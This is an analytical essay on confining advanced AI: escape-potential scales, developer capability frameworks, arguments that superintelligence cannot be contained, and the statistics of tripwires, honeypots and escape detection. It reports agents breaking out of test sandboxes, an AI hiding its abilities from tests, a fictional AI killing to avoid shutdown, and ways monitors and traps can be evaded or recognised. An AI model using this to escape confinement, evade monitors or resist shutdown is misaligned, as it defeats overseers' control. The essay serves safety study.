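| 1 | May achieve its goal in unexpected and unwanted ways | Genetic algorithms | Close monitoring for unwanted behaviour and software exploits |
| 2 | Intentionally tries to hack its environment | Advanced reinforcement learners | The same monitoring, cybersecurity suited to a weak human adversary, staff training and an ethics board |
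| 3* | Has the ability and the drive to break through most cybersecurity and containment | AGI | An air gap, strict rules for interacting with the AI, an ethics board and advice from AI safety experts |

Williams and Yampolskiy don't explain the asterisk on level 3, but it is probably a warning. Their scales for an AI system's autonomy and the complexity of its goals have the same asterisk at level 3, and their scale for how human the system seems has the word "danger" there instead.

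An AI needs the stricter measures in the table if it reaches level 2 or 3 on any of the four scales. For example, Williams and Yampolskiy give Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, an escape potential of 0 because it could only write text, but an autonomy of 2, so it needs the precautions for level 2. Here the rule corrects a weakness in the escape scale. An AI that can only write text may still persuade someone to release it, so a score of 0 is too low for any capable chatbot. Under the same rule, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa would count as a weak adversary because it gets a 2 for seeming human.

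At levels 1 and 2, Williams and Yampolskiy saw little risk of a hostile escape, partly because an AI trained in a simulator is badly prepared for the world outside it. They advised more caution with agents trained in more realistic simulators. The agents in AISI's sandboxes run commands on real operating systems, so this lack of preparation offers little protection against them.

Williams and Yampolskiy consider it impossible to confine a level 3 AI indefinitely, but they still think that people can benefit from a contained AGI "in a limited capacity" if security covers software, hardware and social engineering. That impossibility nearly follows from the definition of a level 3 AI as one that can get through most containment, and it doesn't rule out temporary confinement. A box with a 0.1% chance of failing each day will almost certainly fail eventually, but it has a 69% chance of lasting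 a year and about a 3% chance of lasting ten. Williams and Yampolskiy don't estimate how long a level 3 AI could safely stay in use, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) takes the stronger position that powerful AI systems are uncontainable.

### Ability and drive

The four levels measure more than one quantity. Level 1 is about results, level 2 is about intentions, and level 3 combines ability with drive. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a 2018 case in which an AI playing a video game found a bug that let it raise its score rapidly, without progressing in the game, through a series of apparently random moves. The AI belongs at level 1 if it stumbled on the bug and at level 2 if it was looking for one, but its moves are the same in both cases. Williams and Yampolskiy say that a learner like this doesn't "know" it is breaking the rules.

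The scale also has no category for an AI that could escape but has no drive to. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a security firm's test in which an agent playing a hacking game could win only by breaking out of its virtual machine. The agent broke out quickly. This is evidence that it was able to escape, but not that it had its own drive to, because its instructions gave it a reason to break out.

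For a general-purpose agent, it seems safer to grade on ability alone. Anyone who can instruct the agent can tell it to escape, and an ordinary task may unintentionally give it a reason to if the easiest way to finish is to exploit a flaw in its confinement.

### Turchin's safe operating range

Turchin looked for a level of ability at which an AI is useful but still predictable enough for his measures to hold it, again taking a steadily running reactor as his model. He measured ability by the equivalent number of people working together. He put the useful level at around ten people and judged an AI above a thousand unsafe, because it could break most of the defences he had listed.

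Turchin calls the figure of ten a "rather intuitive bet", based on how many people a boss typically controls in a small organisation. He calls the figure of a thousand an estimate but shows no calculation. He says nothing about the hundredfold gap between the two, and the range would give no guidance to an operator whose AI is equivalent to a hundred people.

Counting people is also a poor way to measure escape potential. A hundred copies of an AI that each work ten times as fast as a person do the work of a thousand people, though each may be no cleverer than one person. The comparison with a boss is too optimistic, because an employee who hears of a plot may report it, while copies of one AI are likely to share the same aims.

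Turchin thought an AI's danger came from a combination of specific strengths (such as coding skill or access to money and human help), general knowledge of the world, and general problem-solving ability. A moderately intelligent AI with the right skills and an internet connection might be more dangerous than a highly intelligent one without them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) bases its risk tiers on a similar trio of autonomy, generality and intelligence.

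Williams and Yampolskiy's rule doesn't account for such combinations because it depends only on the highest score. An AI at level 2 on all four of their scales gets the same precautions as one at level 2 on only one.

### Capability thresholds

Developers have built their own schemes based on capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets measurable thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm, in areas that include cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that has crossed a threshold until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version. In November, OpenAI was still using the framework's "High" and "Critical" ratings for cybersecurity.

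OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classifies a model as Critical if, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. This would also serve as a test of escape ability, because a model that can do this to other people's systems can presumably do it to the system confining it.

The safeguards, however, deal more with who may use the model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released this model, built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers. Vetting keeps the model away from criminals but does not stop it from breaking out of the computer on which an honest customer runs the model's commands.

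OpenAI's documents give some attention to escape. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) during the company's internal use of a model. But it calls the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate and objects that the sections on safeguards don't discuss the level of assurance. That omission matters for confinement because the evidence that a sandbox is secure can range from a proof to someone's opinion.

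OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with specific regulatory obligations in mind. One of the framework's four risk tiers covers loss of control. The other three cover cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are mostly about what people could do with a model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes actual confinement but sorts safeguards by the stage of a model's life. It assigns sandboxes to research, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale to external use. Grading by stage has a practical advantage because a developer always knows which stage a model has reached, even when nobody knows how capable it is.

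### Security levels for model weights

The five security levels of Nevo and colleagues come from a report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting model weights. The levels rank the attackers a developer should be able to stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the most determined operations of the most capable states at level 5.

A developer could therefore reach a high level while giving its own AI broad access to the internet. Some measures do serve both purposes. For example, a tight limit on outgoing data stops a thief from removing the weights and also stops the AI from sending out a copy of itself.

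Ranking attackers is still a good idea to borrow. Williams and Yampolskiy already do so when they compare a level 2 AI to a weak human adversary. Developers could also identify which human attacker an AI most resembles, then test the box against that attacker starting from the inside. This would give the scale a more concrete meaning than "advanced reinforcement learners". The comparison would fit badly for an AI with uneven skills, such as one that finds software flaws as well as a state agency does but plans like a beginner.

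### Choosing a level before the test

Matching the box to the AI requires first knowing how capable the AI is. If a box can hold any AI up to capability c, a test in that box is safe only if the AI is within that limit, which is what the test is supposed to find out. AISI puts its escape benchmark inside a second barrier, but that barrier also has a limit, and the operators have to know that the agent is below it.

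*The AGI Containment Problem* concludes that a container must hold even an AI much more intelligent than its developers expect. The first human-level AI may emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks, and the experiment may lack suitable safeguards. Babcock and his co-authors also expected that an AI aware of being tested would want to pass, even if it lacked the property the test was meant to detect.

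Passing a test is weaker evidence that an AI is safe if the AI can hide its abilities. Suppose a new AI has a 5% chance of being at level 3, a test would expose a level 3 AI 60% of the time, and every safer AI passes. A pass lowers the chance that the AI is at level 3 to about 2%. If a level 3 AI hides its abilities so well that the test exposes it only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

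Williams and Yampolskiy's ratings show how much depends on hindsight. They rated HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts to avoid being shut down. They gave it an escape potential of 2 based on its actions, but 0 based on what people knew beforehand, when its engineers called it perfectly safe. Even beforehand its autonomy was 2, so their rule would have treated it as a weak adversary, which should not have sole control of life support.

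Testing an AI's ability to escape can also cause it to escape. Turchin points out that the Chernobyl disaster happened while the operators were simulating an accident.

### Small steps, strict starts and safety margins

One way around the problem is to increase capability in small steps and test each new version in a box that held the last one. If an AI's ability doubled every six months, the version tested each month would be about 12% more capable than the last. A box that could hold an AI 50% more capable than the current one would last about three and a half months before it needed strengthening.

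Capability may not grow that smoothly. Turchin describes a boxed AI that becomes much more capable with no change to its code or hardware, perhaps because it has found a better way to analyse data. Developers can also cause a jump. Since OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on tools and access, a model could cross the threshold as soon as somebody connects it to new software.

Tests between versions also come too late to guard against what the AI does during training. In reinforcement learning, the AI acts in its environment thousands of times before anyone evaluates the finished version. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges this, and the company said it was working on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

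Developers can instead start with strict confinement and relax it later, as in the procedure that Chen and colleagues take from Yampolskiy. Williams and Yampolskiy's rule has a similar effect because it requires level 3 measures for any AI that is at level 3 or "may reach" it. Nobody can rule out that a new leading model will reach level 3, so the rule, taken literally, would require an air gap for every training run of such a model.

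Developers have not gone as far as air-gapping their training systems. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A training system has no air gap if a wrong setting can connect it to the internet, so operators who intend to start with strict confinement may believe they have an air gap when they don't.

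Strict confinement also slows development. According to eWeek, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards. Strict confinement also prevents operators from learning some of what they want to know, since they can't observe what an AI would do with a network connection if it doesn't have one.

Engineers usually handle uncertainty with safety margins. If a bridge has to carry 10 tonnes, they might build it for 30. This works because load and strength have the same unit, but escape potential has no unit. The nearest equivalent is to confine each AI as if it were one level higher. An AI that hacks its environment would then need an air gap, and one that merely finds odd solutions would be treated as a weak adversary. This would heavily burden much ordinary research, and it would still fail if the rating was two levels too low, as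 HAL's was.

A less burdensome way to leave a safety margin is to act on early signs. In August, OpenAI said that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be Critical. It described its evidence as preliminary but was already tightening its controls, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. Acting early gave the company some extra time, but the early evidence came from a model that it had already trained and was running.

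### A 2026 model on the 2021 scale

Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that AI systems either did not try to escape or could not break out of simulations. This is no longer true. Astra, the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, is a good test case for placing a current system on the Williams and Yampolskiy scale.

The model's ability is at or near level 3. The definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems, only slightly different from level 3's "most" security procedures. GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating, and CNA reports OpenAI's claim that this model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Many sandboxes depend on that kernel. The figures are OpenAI's own, its researchers took part in the work, and not every kernel flaw lets a program out of a sandbox. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with treating such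 a model as a *weak* human adversary.

The evidence on drive is less clear. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that agents from several developers have broken out of test environments without permission. This fits level 2, where an AI intentionally hacks its environment, and would be expected of agents that pursue a task by any route that works. It doesn't show the lasting wish to escape that "drive" seems to mean at level 3, and escapes by other models are only indirect evidence about Astra.

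The most accurate rating for Astra is therefore level 2 by drive and about level 3 by ability. The scale can't express this as one number, but measures are chosen by the level a model "may reach", and a model this able clearly may reach level 3. Williams and Yampolskiy would put it behind an air gap, with strict rules for anyone who talks to it. OpenAI instead prepared it for release with stronger safeguards, and an air gap would prevent it from serving customers over the internet.

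## The case that no grade holds against superintelligence

Williams and Yampolskiy thought that even an air gap could not hold a level 3 AI indefinitely. Some writers go further and say that no box can reliably hold a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. They argue that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is harmful, that a superior mind will find flaws nobody has listed, and that a perfectly sealed AI would be useless.

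### The computability proof

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its proof on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so the procedure can't exist.

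Alfonseca and his co-authors describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives data D about the state of the world. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and, if that run ever stops, carries out an action that harms humans.
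3. Running T on I harms nobody, because it is pure computation with no effect on the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T stops.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would then reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm can't exist.

For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, though mathematicians have been trying to find out since 1742. The checker would have to settle this question to judge HaltHarm correctly.

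Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine can run any program and that the world can supply any input. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain it in every case.

### What the proof does not rule out

The conclusion depends on an unusual definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The second condition makes the task impossible. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless and refuse all others. It would never approve a harmful program if its proofs were sound and its definition of harm were right, but it would refuse some harmless ones. Leaving the computer switched off also prevents all harm from the AI, but it doesn't count as containment under this definition.

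In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the proof, says the checker is unusable because operators might not know whether it was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain the AI. A time limit would fix this, with operators treating a program as refused if the checker hasn't approved it within an hour.

Limiting the AI's running time also helps. If the box cuts the power after N steps, the checker only has to determine whether the program does harm within N steps, which it can do by simulating them. The checker would still need a good enough model of the outside world, which is a hard problem but a different one from the halting problem.

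A limit on memory also makes the question decidable in principle, though not in practice. A computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, so without new input it must stop or start repeating itself within 2ᴹ steps. For one million bits, that number has about 301,000 digits.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose a design that does not require predicting what the AI will do. The AI has to stop after a fixed number of steps, and a separate judge program inspects its output. If the judge rejects the output, the system releases a safe default answer. Every output will then satisfy the judge, whatever the AI is like. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing a judge that recognises harm. They also warn that running the model in a loop, as an AI agent does, can remove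 the guarantee. The loop may never end, so they propose a counter that covers the entire loop. A judge that approves each step may also miss the harm in the whole sequence.

Many confinement measures work without anyone predicting what a program will do. An air gap blocks network traffic from harmless and harmful programs alike. The proof relies on a barrier of this kind, since step 3 assumes that T can't affect the outside world while it runs. Before presenting the proof, Alfonseca and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a perfect box in which experts test an AI to decide whether to let it out. The theorem shows that no procedure can make that decision correctly for every AI, but it doesn't show that an AI will escape the box, despite the paper's title.

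### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The proof also concerns all programs at once, while operators have to judge only one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares this to mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. It concedes that a complex AI may still be unpredictable in practice, and considers this a great potential source of risk.

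Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but think these restrictions would prevent a superintelligence from helping with epidemics, poverty or climate change. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't prove this claim about what makes an AI useful.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs but expects the first general AI to be close to arbitrary. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference may attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop only 100. He calculates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have at most a 9% chance of building the first general AI, so its makers would probably not have designed it for safety from the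 start.

Workshop attendance is a poor measure of how much developers care about safety. More importantly, a carelessly built AI is still one particular program. Verifying it may be extremely hard, but the theorem doesn't show that it is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues' own example, the busy beaver, shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols on a blank tape before stopping as any machine with the same number of internal states can. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2021 the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the best known machine was the best possible. But the work took decades, and a modern AI system is far more complicated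 than a five-state machine.

### Incompleteness and unpredictability

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, bases another argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. By this theorem, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program can list, contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Haider compares these statements to the order "Disobey this order", which she takes from Yampolskiy. Obeying the order means disobeying it, and vice versa. She concludes that explicit control, meaning control by direct commands, is a flawed idea and that absolute containment is therefore impossible in theory.

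The paradox shows that no AI can obey every order its operators might give. Containment doesn't require this, because it can restrict what an AI is able to do without giving it any orders. If an oracle can only answer yes or no, it will respond to "Disobey this order" with one of those answers or with none, and it will stay in its box either way.

Haider also uses Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove that everything it proves is true. In her example, an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and it wants to build a more powerful successor. Suppose the successor follows the same rule. To approve it, Deep Thought 1.0 would need to trust the successor's proofs, but it can't prove that they're reliable if the successor uses the same axioms or stronger ones.

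This is a serious obstacle to guaranteeing the goals of an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself. It matters much less for a box that stays the same, because engineers can verify the box's software from outside with a separate proof system. They have to trust that system without a complete proof that it is sound, but the rest of mathematics also relies on this kind of trust.

Yampolskiy's argument from unpredictability is simpler. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. By definition, no person is that intelligent, so nobody can predict them. The argument works against predicting every decision, but operators may need to predict much less. A chess player can't foresee a strong program's moves, but she knows it will move its bishops diagonally. Yampolskiy himself allows that statistical predictions could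 do better than chance.

Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI does and to keep it within safety requirements in every situation. By this definition, control fails whenever an AI is unpredictable, yet prisons hold many people whose actions nobody can predict.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* combines Gödel's and Turing's theorems to conclude that any sufficiently expressive AI will show undecidable and unpredictable behaviour. A modern spreadsheet is expressive enough for Turing's theorem to apply, so such expressiveness can't be what makes a superintelligence uncontainable.

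Logical limits apply to the AI as well. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that if an AI system is accurate, trusted and always finishes, there are planning problems that humans can provably solve and the system can't. A superintelligence also can't have a general method for deciding whether an arbitrary monitoring program will ever raise an alarm. This gives its operators little protection, because the AI only has to get past one particular monitor. Likewise, the operators only have to verify one particular box.

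### The flaw nobody listed

The argument from unknown flaws is that designers can close only the escape routes they know about, and a much more capable mind may find others. This argument doesn't need a theorem, and it is harder to answer than one that does. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that proofs of safety describe mathematical computers, while real computers are physical. A proof that depends on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

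Known physics is enough to cause this problem. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment that used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits was instead a radio receiver that amplified a signal from nearby computers. The program found this physical route, which the experimenters hadn't planned, by trying many circuits and keeping those that scored well. It had no knowledge of radio and no goal of escaping.

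However, the search could run real circuits and see how each one scored. An AI behind a good barrier may get no feedback from the outside, and its failed attempts may alert its operators. Intelligence can replace some of this experimentation, but nobody knows how much.

A superintelligence also can't find a flaw that doesn't exist. It can't beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, because that player can always force a draw. A correctly built one-bit channel is similar, since no message can get two bits through it. An operating system with millions of lines of code is more like chess, where a stronger player keeps finding possibilities that a weaker one missed. The argument is therefore strongest against complicated boxes.

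Testers can estimate how many flaws they have missed, within limits. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a sandbox and another finds 15, with 10 found by both. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, so it may have found about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. But this calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. A superintelligence might use flaws that no human could find, and these would never appear in the count.

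Christiano's encrypted box covers unlisted channels, but only if certain lattice problems have no efficient solution. If such a solution exists, a superintelligence is more likely than anyone else to find it.

Yampolskiy's most general claim is that every security system will eventually fail, and that anyone whose system hasn't failed should "just wait longer". No observation could refute this, because a system that is still secure could still fail later. The claim also doesn't follow from every system having some risk. If a box has a 1% chance of failing in its first year and the operators halve the risk each year, the chance that it ever fails is less than 2%. But if the box stayed the same while the AI inside kept improving, the risk would rise, and Yampolskiy's prediction would then be reasonable.

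### Usefulness and competition

Like Chalmers, Alfonseca and colleagues point out that completely isolating an AI, for example in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), would forgo its benefits. But a less isolated AI might be useful and still be unable to escape. Yampolskiy himself thinks that developers could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only limited risk.

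The more worrying version of the argument is that developers may gain by weakening confinement. Yampolskiy expects uncontrolled AI designs to outcompete controlled ones if they are more capable. Suppose that loosening a box would earn a developer $2 billion but add a 1% chance of an escape that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion. If the developer would bear only a tenth of it, or $1 billion, it gains by loosening the box even though the world as a whole has an expected net loss of $8 billion.

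Regulation or liability could change the developer's choice. If the developer had to bear half of the expected cost, or $5 billion, it would keep the box closed. But few companies could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, so rules that apply before an escape would probably work better than damages afterwards. The rules would also have to cover competitors, including those in other countries, because a secure box in one laboratory doesn't protect against an equally capable AI that another laboratory runs without one.

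By this argument, developers will probably stop using strict confinement even if it is technically possible, which can be as bad for public safety as if it were impossible.

### Confinement as a way to buy time

Sceptics deny that confinement could hold a superintelligence indefinitely, but proponents don't usually claim that it could. Yampolskiy expected his protocol to gain researchers only a little time, and in later work he calls measures that limit an AI's capabilities "at best temporary". Babcock and colleagues designed their container for testing. Haider recommends imperfect containment, with monitoring and human oversight, over pursuing absolute control. Both sides could therefore accept confinement that works for a limited time, such as six months.

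Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI is hostile. Its operators test it for six months, then release it if it passes, and a hostile AI does catastrophic damage if it gets out. Let f be the chance that a hostile AI escapes during the test period and d the chance that the tests expose one that hasn't escaped. The total risk is

P = 0.1 × [f + (1 − f)(1 − d)].

Releasing the AI immediately would carry a risk of 10%.

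| Monthly chance that a hostile AI escapes | Risk if tests expose 60% | Risk if tests expose 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

If a hostile AI has a 1% chance of escaping each month, a perfect box would reduce the risk only from 4.4% to 4.0%, while better tests would reduce it to 1.5%. If the monthly chance of escape is 50%, the test period is almost useless. A superintelligence could increase the risk both by escaping more easily and by passing the tests more convincingly.

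The operators also need a plan for the end of the period. Alfonseca and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's earlier view that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box. But he also considers permanent confinement unattainable, so the operators can't rely on keeping the AI running in its box forever. If they don't trust the AI enough to release it and don't trust the box to hold it, they should switch the AI off. They would keep what they had learned from the tests, but a competitor might use the same six months to catch up.

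### Superintelligence and systems near human level

Yampolskiy and Haider both concentrate on superintelligence that improves itself repeatedly, and neither claims to have analysed every kind of AI. Yampolskiy chose this worst case because a solution to it would also cover easier ones. However, a failure to control a superintelligence wouldn't show that weaker systems are uncontrollable. He agrees that people can fully verify a simple program for playing noughts and crosses, and he leaves the cases between that and superintelligence for later work.

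The computability proof applies to ordinary software as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, because it could adapt, but that reason is separate from the proof. The argument from unpredictability applies only to an AI that is more intelligent than any person.

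An AI needs only specific skills to find unknown flaws in its box, so it could escape long before it is superintelligent. GPT-6 Cyber reportedly helped to find flaws in the Linux kernel, which is an early sign of this. There is no comparable evidence that any current AI could exploit undiscovered physics. The pressure to loosen boxes doesn't depend on superintelligence either, because customers already want AI agents with internet access.

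When an AI is near human level, a red team's failure to break its box is still useful evidence that the box is secure, and if the AI escapes, operators may be able to contain it, repair the flaw and try again. Yampolskiy expects people to have several attempts at these easier problems but only one at controlling a superintelligence.

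## Whether tripwires, honeypots and escape detection add assurance

Operators can repair a sandbox after an escape only if they notice the escape. An alarm usually doesn't make an escape less likely, as a stronger sandbox does, but it reveals the escape and lets somebody respond sooner.

Suppose one box has a 1% chance of an escape each year, and its operators would take 100 days to notice. Another has a 5% chance, but its operators would stop the AI within a day. On average, the first box allows one day of uncontrolled activity a year and the second allows 0.05 days, so the second is better even though an escape is more likely. The first box is better if the damage is immediate. For example, a short message can leak across an air gap in seconds, and operators who detect the leak a day later can't recall the message.

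An alarm helps confine an AI only if at least one barrier still holds when the operators respond, as in the layered box that *The AGI Containment Problem* describes.

### Tripwires on a running AI

Bostrom's tripwires work without the AI's knowledge. According to *Superintelligence 13*, they can test behaviour, ability or content. For example, they might look for an attempted network connection, a sudden rise in programming skill, or a plan to deceive someone. *The AGI Containment Problem* also treats the "assert" statements in ordinary software as tripwires. These stop a program when something that should always be true is false.

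Babcock and colleagues divide tripwires into semantic and technical ones. Semantic tripwires check what the AI is thinking or planning, including any plans to deceive its developers. Technical tripwires check only how its program runs, including any changes to its own code. In 2017 they considered it too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew what algorithms a future AI would use.

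Semantic checks are now possible for models that write out their reasoning before answering. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used separate copies of GPT-5.2 to search that model's reasoning for signs that it thought it was in a test. They warn that such monitoring depends on the reasoning being readable and accurately reflecting the model's intentions, which may not be true of future models.

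Turchin lists about ten triggers. Some are technical, such as a jump in energy or memory use, an attempt to read the source code, or a checksum (a number computed from the code) that no longer matches. Others are semantic, such as a change in the AI's goals or a sharp rise in how much it expects to achieve. Such a rise might mean that the AI has discovered a powerful new option, which the operators would want to identify.

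A rule against removing or inspecting tripwires is hard to enforce if the AI controls its own hardware or can read all of its own memory. Babcock and colleagues therefore want security boundaries inside the container, between the AI and the tripwires, so that the AI can't learn what the tripwires don't cover. Turchin suggests using a neural network that has learned the AI's normal patterns of activity as a tripwire. Nobody could reveal its exact criteria because nobody would know them, but this would also make it hard for its operators to say what it might miss.

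### What a silent tripwire proves

If a tripwire has not gone off, the AI may have attempted nothing, it may have attempted something the tripwire doesn't cover, or the tripwire may be broken. Operators can rule out a broken tripwire by deliberately setting it off from time to time, but they have no such test for gaps in its coverage.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI will try to escape during a month, and a tripwire catches 95% of the attempts it covers. If it covers every kind of attempt, a month without an alarm reduces the chance that an attempt occurred to about 0.6%. If it covers only half, the chance falls only to 5.5%, and raising the catch rate to 100% would lower it only to 5.3%. A tripwire's catch rate in tests is weak evidence of its coverage, because testers can stage only the attempts they have thought of.

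An AI can cause harm without trying to escape. Turchin takes an example from the writer Stanisław Lem, in which an AI changes the composition of toothpaste because it has calculated that this will lower human fertility and so solve ecological problems. The AI isn't rebelling, and its plan may look normal to a monitor that checks for deception or escape.

### Why most alarms are false

Real escape attempts may be rare, in which case most alarms could be false even if the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a real attempt, and a detector catches 95% of these but also goes off in 1% of harmless runs. A million runs would include 100 real attempts, of which the detector would catch 95. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 runs. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 1%, would be real.

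At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. Babcock and colleagues worried that developers would ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to raise false alarms, "to disastrous effect". In this example, a developer who dismissed every alarm unchecked would be right 99% of the time.

Catching more of the attempts barely helps. Even a detector that caught all 100 would be right in only about 1% of its alarms. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

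| False alarms in harmless runs | Alarms per million runs | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,095 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 195 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 105 | 90% |

A test of the detector can hide the problem. If the testers use equal numbers of staged attempts and harmless runs, 99% of its alarms will be correct, but attempts are 5,000 times as common in the test as in use.

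Operators could pass every alarm to a second detector with the same error rates. If the two detectors made their mistakes independently, the second would confirm about 90 of the 95 real alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the confirmed alarms would be real. But two detectors that look for similar signs will often make the same mistakes, as the correlated defences against jailbreaks do.

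### Honeypots

A honeypot reduces false alarms because an AI has no legitimate reason to touch it. Bostrom suggested combining "honey pots" with tripwires, so that an AI with bad intentions would reveal itself through its actions. Turchin's "false baits" are apparent shortcuts to more power, such as decoy source code or an option to get more memory. Babcock and colleagues propose fake escape paths fitted with tripwires and recommend drawing on existing honeypot research in computer security.

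Suppose that a honeypot catches only half of real attempts, because the AI doesn't always find the bait, and that one in 100,000 harmless runs touches it by accident. Under the same assumptions as before, a million runs would produce 50 real alarms and about 10 false ones. The honeypot would miss many more attempts than the detector that catches 95%, but five out of six of its alarms would be real, and there would be few enough for operators to investigate them all.

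Accidental triggers won't always be rare. An AI agent searching a computer for a configuration file may open every folder, including the decoy. A good decoy therefore takes several deliberate steps to trigger, such as finding a password and then using it where the task gives no reason to.

Honeypots can also deter an AI. Turchin argues that an AI that is never sure whether it is in a simulation will avoid actions that might get it switched off. If traps outnumber real opportunities by 99 to 1 and look the same, an AI that takes the first opening it finds will be caught 99% of the time. He adds that the threat of being switched off might not restrain an AI that sincerely believes it is doing its job. Such an AI would still take the bait, and the operators would learn from it.

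### What clean trials show

An AI that ignores honeypots provides measurable evidence of good behaviour. An AI that took 1% of its opportunities to misbehave would ignore 300 honeypots in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 clean trials, operators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the AI's true rate of misbehaviour is below about 1%. At the same confidence level, the limit after n clean trials is roughly 3/n, so operators would need about 30,000 clean trials to lower it to one in 10,000.

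A limit of 1% is weak for an AI that operators use often. At that rate, an AI with 100 real opportunities would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of taking at least one. Even large studies are unlikely to detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to show a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

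The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the opportunities the AI will meet in use. Three hundred copies of one trap mostly measure the response to that trap. More importantly, it assumes that the AI can't tell a trap from a real opportunity. If it recognises a share d of the traps and leaves those alone, the trials test it only in the remaining 1 − d, and the limit on the true rate p becomes

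p < 0.01 / (1 − d).

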